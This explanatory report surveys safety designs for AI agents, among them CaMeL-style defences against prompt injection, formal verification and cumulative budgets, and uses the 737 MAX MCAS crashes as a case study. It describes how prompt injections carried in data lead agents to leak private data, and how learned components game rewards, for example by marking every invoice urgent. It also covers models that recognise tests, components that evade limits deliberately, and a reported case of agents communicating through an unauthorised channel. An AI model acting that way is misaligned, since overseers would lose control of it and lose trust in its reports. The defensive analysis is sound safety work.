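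Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to do both jobs. They tested it in simulated driving, in online shopping with a budget, and as an assistant that advises a human driver. They report that it was safer and did better on the tasks than guardrails that only flag and block. The same guardrail can protect different agents because it needs only their text, not their weights.

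This is a form of switching, but without a verified backup. The monitor and the fallback policy are both learned, and the fallback writes a reply by combining its safety estimates with the ordinary language model's preferences. An unfamiliar danger could therefore cause the monitor and the fallback to fail at the same time.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this by fixing the plan before the agent sees any such text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

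1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a *quarantined* model, which can read the text but can't use tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written in code check these labels and allow or refuse the call.

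For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm. A hidden instruction to email the payroll to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The policies are meant to prevent this, for instance by blocking emails that would send private data to an address from an untrusted source.

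CaMeL limits what outside text can influence, but it has no trusted plan to use as a baseline for limiting changes in the privileged model's plan. If that model produces a plan that doesn't match the request, CaMeL will carry it out unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

### What a fixed plan costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks. One agent delegated the work to four specialist agents, and each agent ran CaMeL. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

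| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The average loss was 21.6 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose less under the restrictions, and GPT-5.5's small loss supports this. But Fable 5 lost about as much as the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is too early to expect the loss to disappear as models improve.

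Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the branches it wrote in advance, while an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The main agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

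In a separate test with 949 attacks on each model, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but adding CaMeL cut the model's success on ordinary tasks in that test from 86.6% to 73.2%.

CaMeL looks like a poor trade-off for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection of the plan also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Whether this is worth 13 points depends on what the agent can do. It probably is for an agent that can move money, but probably isn't for one that only summarises public web pages.

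The guarantee for a single agent also does not extend to a group of agents. In one demonstration, the main agent fetched information about job applicants from a database that contained a hidden instruction. It put a summary into its request to a second agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

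Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack in their benchmark then succeeded. The fix lowered scores on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

### Plans for using a computer screen

Planning ahead is much harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for everything it might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. At each step, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the output and picks a branch.

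For agents that call well-defined tools, such as one for sending email, plans averaged 52 lines of code and 4 branches. For computer use, they averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. About half of the plan consisted of fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that this approach keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. For that figure, the agent had five attempts at each of 109 tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Five attempts are reasonable if the agent works on a copy of the computer and something can identify a successful attempt, but an agent that sends real emails can't undo the failed ones.

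The length of these plans also makes human approval difficult. Few users would read 213 lines of code before letting an agent change a setting, and fewer would notice a bad branch among 40. Users could more realistically review a plan of five tool calls, or a short list of a plan's consequential calls.

Software can check some properties of a long plan more reliably than a person can. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path it might take, then uses a *model checker* to search all the paths for violations of a rule. A security team's rule might be "never disconnect a machine without approval" or "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives it as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

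The check runs before the agent uses any tools, so it can reject a plan whose only fault is in the last step. It assumes that a loop could stop or continue at any point, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also proves only that a plan follows the rules someone has written, so a plan could ask for approval, close every ticket and still disconnect the wrong machine.

### Why few of these are small corrections

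Most of these designs are permission systems or forms of filtering and switching:

| Design | What the model may do | Closest method in control engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Governed APA | Raise the level of scrutiny above the rule's minimum | Bounded correction |
| VerAct | Take any action that meets the written constraints | Safety filter that rejects actions |
| Agent-Lock | Take permitted actions within quotas | Filter with a limit on accumulated use |
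| *From Refusal to Recovery* | Act freely until the monitor predicts failure | Switching, with a learned backup |
| CaMeL | Write any plan before seeing untrusted text | Restriction on information, with a filter |

One reason is that many of an agent's actions have no natural size. Quotas work for payments, which have amounts, and for deletions, which have file counts, but a click has no such measure. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Moving the pointer by 20 pixels could change "cancel" to "delete". A limit on that distance would be easy to enforce, but the distance has almost no relation to the harm.

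Another reason is that nothing corrects an agent's errors the way a stable baseline does in a control loop. A well-damped machine settles after each small push, but an ordinary workflow has no step that makes a recipient forget a confidential message, so small disclosures add up.

Some digital work allows recovery. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, and an unsent draft does no harm. Agent-Lock's standard format for a proposed action includes a plan for undoing it. Designers can make more of an agent's work recoverable by giving the agent test copies and delaying irreversible steps. This probably improves safety more than trying to define what counts as a small edit.

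The most basic problem is that an AI agent has no verified baseline to correct. A robot's baseline can already pick up a ball some of the time, so a small adjustment can turn a near miss into a success. No checked procedure comes close to researching a market and negotiating with three suppliers, and if one did, there would be much less need for the agent. The systems that come close are other language models, which nobody has verified.

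Filters and permissions avoid this problem because their designers only have to describe what the agent must not do. A rule against spending more than £500 takes one line of code, while a procedure for choosing a good supplier could take years to write and still miss important cases.

### The case for a verified baseline

Some researchers think much stronger guarantees are worth pursuing anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

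Proofs are attractive because they cover every situation in the world model, not just the ones somebody tested. This matters most for rare disasters and for capable agents that might behave differently when they recognise a test.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme based on similar ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out its thesis. The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Technical Area 2, which was meant to develop a general-purpose version of the approach, has been cancelled. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explains that the programme stopped selecting a team for that work and widened its mathematical tools beyond controlling physical systems to include checking software and hardware.

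According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on those tools and on cybersecurity, in response to rapid progress in AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that could let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster than before.

ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress, not to a failed experiment, so the cancellation doesn't show that the original idea was impossible. But the proof now applies to what the agent produces instead of to the agent itself. If an agent writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, a small trusted checker can accept or reject the result, however unreliable the agent is. The sorting example for Simplex worked the same way.

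### Cheaper proofs and the remaining gap

Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle, but AI has made it much easier. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

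Long proofs about operating systems, payment software or robot controllers should become affordable when agents write them. More systems could then have a verified baseline, and engineers could reverify the software whenever they changed it.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help as much with deciding what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Feit–Thompson theorem long before Gonthier's team started, but for an email agent, somebody would first have to turn "don't reveal confidential information to outsiders" into a precise rule. They would have to decide whether contractors with company email addresses count as outsiders. They would also have to decide what counts as confidential. If every value derived from a confidential file does, the agent can't tell a customer the delivery date in that file, but if paraphrases don't, it can leak the whole file in other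 words.

The world model has a similar gap. A few equations describe a room's temperature fairly well, and engineers can check their predictions with a thermometer, but no comparable equations predict how a supplier will react to a message. A valid proof about a model of the supplier could still be wrong about the supplier. AI could help by suggesting specifications and searching for cases they miss, but people would still have to decide whether the result is what they want.

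### Where usefulness survives

Agents keep most of their usefulness when the user's request already determines most of the steps. For tasks such as booking a room, updating a record or sending a standard notice, a designer can fix the order of the steps, check the recipient and amount, and let the model interpret the request and write the text. GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points on the industrial tasks, which suggests that a strong model can sometimes work well under such a plan.

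Checks also do little to restrict an agent when a program can verify the finished work. The agent can search freely for a proof or a piece of code if nothing uses the result until it passes. This is safe only if the agent works in an isolated environment, because checking the final code can't undo damage the agent did while writing it.

The agent loses much more capability when it has to discover what to do as it goes. "Carry out the requests in this client's latest email" is a simple task for a human assistant, but the steps are in the email, which CaMeL prevents the planner from reading. Investigating a fault or exploring an unfamiliar website has the same problem. The designer can allow more branches, ask a person at each new step, or let the agent read the text and accept the risk.

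For a mixed job, the best compromise is probably to apply the checked procedure only to the few actions that could do serious harm. An agent could research suppliers and draft messages freely on a test copy of the company's files. A separate checked procedure would then verify each supplier's bank details, enforce the spending limit and ask a person to approve the final order. This would limit the money lost to a mistake, though the research could still be poor and the drafts misleading.

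## How can a component do harm while staying within its bound?

A £500 limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred payments. A similar gap contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The planes' Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) made limited automatic corrections to what the pilots were doing. It had no learned parts, but official investigators have described its limit and its failure in detail.

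### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US regulator (FAA, 2020), these engines would have made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft approached a stall or turned very tightly. MCAS restored the required feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that pilots adjust to balance, or "trim", the aircraft. Pilots also control pitch by pushing or pulling the column, which moves the elevators.

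MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down, until it reached a limit. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, gives the original limit as 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more correction at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect.

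This limit applied to each activation, whatever the stabiliser's position. MCAS reset whenever the pilots used the electric trim switches. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time, so every activation would start from about the same position.

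If the pilots pressed the switches only briefly, the movements added up. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations without proper correction were enough to reach the end of its travel, compared with seven under the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

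On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported some of the warnings afterwards but not the stabiliser's movements.

Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming back far enough after each one, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. In one case, according to KNKT, an eight-second movement took the trim indicator from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer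 brought it back only to 3.6. The force needed on the column eventually passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea. KNKT notes that the MCAS commands stayed within the 2.5-degree limit.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB reports that the crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor after two MCAS activations, while the aircraft was still out of trim. The data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two very short trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

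### Why the safety analysis missed the danger

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The next level, "hazardous", requires a rate below once in 10 million flight hours, which KNKT says generally means using two sensors. A hazardous rating would also have required more detailed analyses, which could have revealed that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

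The classification depended on how pilots would react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond within three seconds and promptly trim away the extra force. On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds but didn't use the trim switches until the first activation had run for ten seconds.

Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that might trigger MCAS. The pilots therefore didn't face the vibrating control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the fault would also produce. On the real flights, these effects distracted the crews and made the cause harder to identify.

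Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each movement fully. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes two warnings that this expectation was too optimistic, neither of which the FAA learned about. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 test flight, repeated activations made the aircraft hard to trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA questioned this, but Boeing found "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments.

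The classification remained "major" when the low-speed limit rose to more than four times its original value. It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the new limit. According to one passage in KNKT's report, pilots tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated the hazard as minor, but according to another, the simulations never went beyond 0.6 degrees.

Boeing also left the stabiliser's main safety assessment out of date. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. AVweb's *Review Panel*, reporting on an international review of the certification, says that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Each group could therefore find its own part acceptable without considering how a bad sensor reading, repeated activations and a confused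 crew would combine.

### What the redesign limits

Boeing kept the 2.5-degree limit but applied it to the whole period of high angle of attack instead of to each activation. Using the trim switches now pauses MCAS without resetting the limit. The redesigned system also compares the two sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. A further limit, based on the stabiliser's position, stops MCAS while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

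Limiting the total alone wasn't enough. According to the FAA's description, the allowance returns once the measured angle falls well below the threshold, so a faulty reading that swings up and down could start one period after another. The new software filters out such readings, and the position limit adds protection if the filter fails.

### When small steps add up

Bounded corrections can cause the same problem in other systems. The remedy is a *cumulative budget*, which limits the total over a period as well as each step:

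$$|c_t| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{t\ \text{in the period}} |c_t| \le B$$

Here c_t is the correction at step t, ε is the limit on each step, and B is the total budget. An agent limited to £500 per payment and £2,000 per day could lose at most £2,000 before the next day's budget begins. The absolute values prevent corrections in opposite directions from cancelling out, which matters if each one causes wear or costs money.

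The right period for a budget depends on how quickly the harm disappears. A house soon returns to its normal temperature after an hour of bad heating corrections, so a daily budget may be enough. An agent that handles a secret needs one budget for everything it will ever reveal about that secret, because disclosure can't be undone. As the many-step calculations for control loops and random policies showed, even a tiny limit per step gives little protection over a long run if nothing undoes the damage.

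The component must not be able to renew its own budget, either directly or by causing the event that renews it. Ten copies of an agent with £2,000 each can spend £20,000, so they need a shared budget. A separate quota for each computer in a network has the same weakness, since an agent could take one disruptive action on every machine. If the budget runs out halfway through a task, the baseline should be able to finish the task or stop safely.

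### When the reference moves

A bound limits the change from some starting point, so if that point moves, the component can make the full change again. MCAS measured each new movement from wherever the stabiliser was, so successive movements could add up. The X-15's adaptive controller had a related weakness, because a slower loop kept moving the position its servo worked around.

Repeated training can do this to a language model. Suppose each round may make any output at most 1.1 times as likely as it was after the previous round. After 50 rounds, the output could be

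$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

times as likely as it was at the start. A harmful answer that the original model gave once in a million attempts could then appear about once in 8,500. After 100 rounds, the factor could be nearly 14,000. Every round would still have met its limit.

The simplest remedy is to keep the original model and compare every new version with it. If the designer wants a total ratio of at most 10 after 50 equal rounds, each round can allow only about 1.047. When a later model has to become the reference, its developers should assess it as a new baseline, including all changes since the last full assessment.

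Regulators face a version of this problem with products that manufacturers modify over decades. The MAX was the latest addition to a type certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967. Current safety rules applied to the parts of the MAX that had changed significantly, so the comparison with older models wasn't the only safeguard. But The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes a US government finding that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one of them, so the FAA didn't focus on it.

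### When a small correction has a large effect

Even one permitted correction can cause harm if the system is already close to a dangerous threshold. Suppose the heating in an empty house holds the rooms at 5 °C to keep the pipes from freezing, and a pipe in an outside wall is 4.5 degrees colder than the rooms, so its water is at 0.5 °C. If the learned component lowers the setpoint by one degree, as its limit allows, the pipe can cool to −0.5 °C and eventually burst. The same correction would hardly matter in an occupied house at 20 °C.

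Designers can reduce the limit to zero near a tipping point, or keep the baseline far enough away that the largest correction can't reach it. Holding the empty house at 7 °C would use some extra fuel but leave the pipe at 1.5 °C even after the worst correction. Both solutions require someone to know about the pipe. Where tipping points are hard to find, it is safer to use the learned component only in conditions engineers have studied well.

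The bound may also measure the wrong thing. An editing assistant that can change only one character in a medical record could delete the decimal point from "5.0 mg", turning it into "50 mg". A limit on changes to a language model's weights has a similar weakness, since a small change can greatly alter the model's behaviour. For MCAS, the stabiliser's movement in one activation mattered less than how much control the pilots still had.

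Designers can choose a better bound by starting with the harm and working back to something measurable. The editing assistant could have a limit on changes to the dose itself, with a pharmacist approving anything larger. If the harm is hard to measure during operation, engineers can limit the commands instead and check their effects in simulation, as the F-15 team did.

### When the baseline does the damage

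A correction can also do harm by triggering a much larger response from the baseline. For example, an office's verified procedure might pay ordinary invoices after two people approve them, but urgent ones after only one approval. A learned component can only mark invoices as urgent. If its reward depends on how quickly invoices get paid, it may learn to mark them all urgent. The procedure would then pay every invoice after a single approval, even though the component never handles payments itself.

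MCAS had a similar weakness, though it came from the design and not from learning. Pilots naturally responded to a nose-down movement by trimming the nose up, which reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. An analysis that assumed one movement followed by an ideal response could not capture this loop.

A learned component can exploit the baseline's mistakes as well as its reactions. If the baseline procedure fails to recognise duplicate invoices, a component rewarded for each payment may learn to submit invoices twice. Similarly, a base model that gives too much probability to a bad answer makes it easier to exploit the reward under a KL penalty.

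To prevent this, engineers have to verify the baseline and the component together, including corrections that switch the baseline into another mode. They can also count the baseline's response against the component's budget. In the invoice example, a daily limit on the total value of payments marked urgent would be much more useful than a limit on how many flags the component can set. The baseline should also get its most important information from sources that the component can't change.

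### When limits loosen over time

A strict limit has drawbacks every day, but its benefit may be visible only in a rare emergency. After a year without an accident, people may reasonably ask whether the limit is too strict, even though it may be the reason there was no accident.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of up to £500 each without an incident. Its owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such payments go wrong, if the payments are independent and conditions stay the same. At that rate, the expected loss is at most £1.50 per payment. If the limit rises to £50,000, the expected loss at the same rate is up to £150 per payment, and the rate may also rise because larger payments attract more fraud.

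A fault's history can be just as misleading when a new component makes the fault more dangerous. KNKT reports 27 stall warnings on 737s during or shortly after takeoff between 2001 and 2018. In at least 26 cases, the crew turned back, diverted or continued to their destination. Most of the warnings came from faulty angle-of-attack readings, but older 737s didn't have MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a bad reading. The older planes' record was therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the same fault would be on the MAX.

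Boeing raised the MCAS limit to improve handling, before the MAX had any safety record in airline service. Whatever the reason for changing a limit, engineers should write down why the old one was chosen, then repeat the worst-case analysis with the new one. Temporary increases should expire automatically, so that someone has to justify keeping them. Reports of near misses are also useful, particularly if they go to someone who doesn't lose money or miss a deadline when the limit stays the same.

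### When influence takes another route

Designers can carefully limit an agent's payments but overlook the notes it writes, which a manager reads before approving other payments. If the notes are misleading, the agent may influence far more money than it can spend. Its authority includes the effects of what it tells people and other programs.

According to the independent evaluator METR, in July 2026 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another through an unauthorised channel.

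The first countermeasure is to list everything a component can write to or change, including shared files and messages to other agents, and to block whatever it doesn't need. Designers will probably miss something, so they should also measure the outcome directly. For example, a company could compare its total spending in weeks with and without the agent. An unexplained difference would suggest that the agent affects spending in ways its payment limit doesn't cover, although the comparison could easily miss rare or delayed effects.

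### Accident, optimisation pressure and deliberate evasion

The same gap in a bound is more dangerous when something searches for it. In an accident such as the MCAS crashes, a fault happens to coincide with a weakness in the design. Under *optimisation pressure*, training reinforces whatever behaviour works, so it can find a weakness even if the component has no information about the limit. In *deliberate evasion*, the component uses information about the limit or the people enforcing it to choose actions that get around them.

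Suppose a weakness appears in one in a million attempts. A system that makes 10,000 attempts a year would encounter it by accident about once a century. Training with 10 million attempts would encounter it about ten times. If exploiting it earned more reward than doing the task as intended, training would make the exploit more common. A component capable of deliberate evasion might need only one attempt, if it can work out where the weakness is.

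| Countermeasure | Accident | Optimisation pressure | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative budget enforced by separate software | Limits total damage | Limits whatever the budget counts | Works if the component can't change the software or act outside the budget |
| Comparing two sensors | Works well if their faults are independent | Less reliable, because training may find cases where both are wrong | Works only if the component can't influence both readings |
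| Testing before use | Finds faults that are common enough | Needs repeating after training, with measures that training didn't reward | Weak evidence if the component can recognise a test |
| Human supervision | Works if people have enough time and clear information | May miss behaviour that looks successful | Weak if the component can influence what people see |
| Worst-case analysis of permitted outputs | Works within its assumptions | Works within its assumptions | Works within its assumptions |

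How well comparing two sensors catches errors depends on why the sensors fail. If each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But those odds don't apply if a component benefits from making both readings wrong and has some way to do it. Preventing the component from affecting the sensors is then much more useful than adding a third sensor.

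Worst-case analysis is the most robust countermeasure because it works whatever the cause of the harm. Boeing's analysis of MCAS would have been much stronger if it had assumed a persistent false sensor reading, activations as often as the software allowed, and pilots who only partly corrected each one. Nobody can list every sequence of actions permitted to a modern AI agent, so designers have to reduce the number of possible sequences by limiting the agent's tools, total spending and access to other systems.

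Good behaviour under a strict limit is particularly weak evidence against deliberate evasion, because a component that behaved well only until it gained more authority would have the same record as a safe one. Before raising a component's limit, its owners should therefore check that they could tolerate the worst it could do under the new limit.
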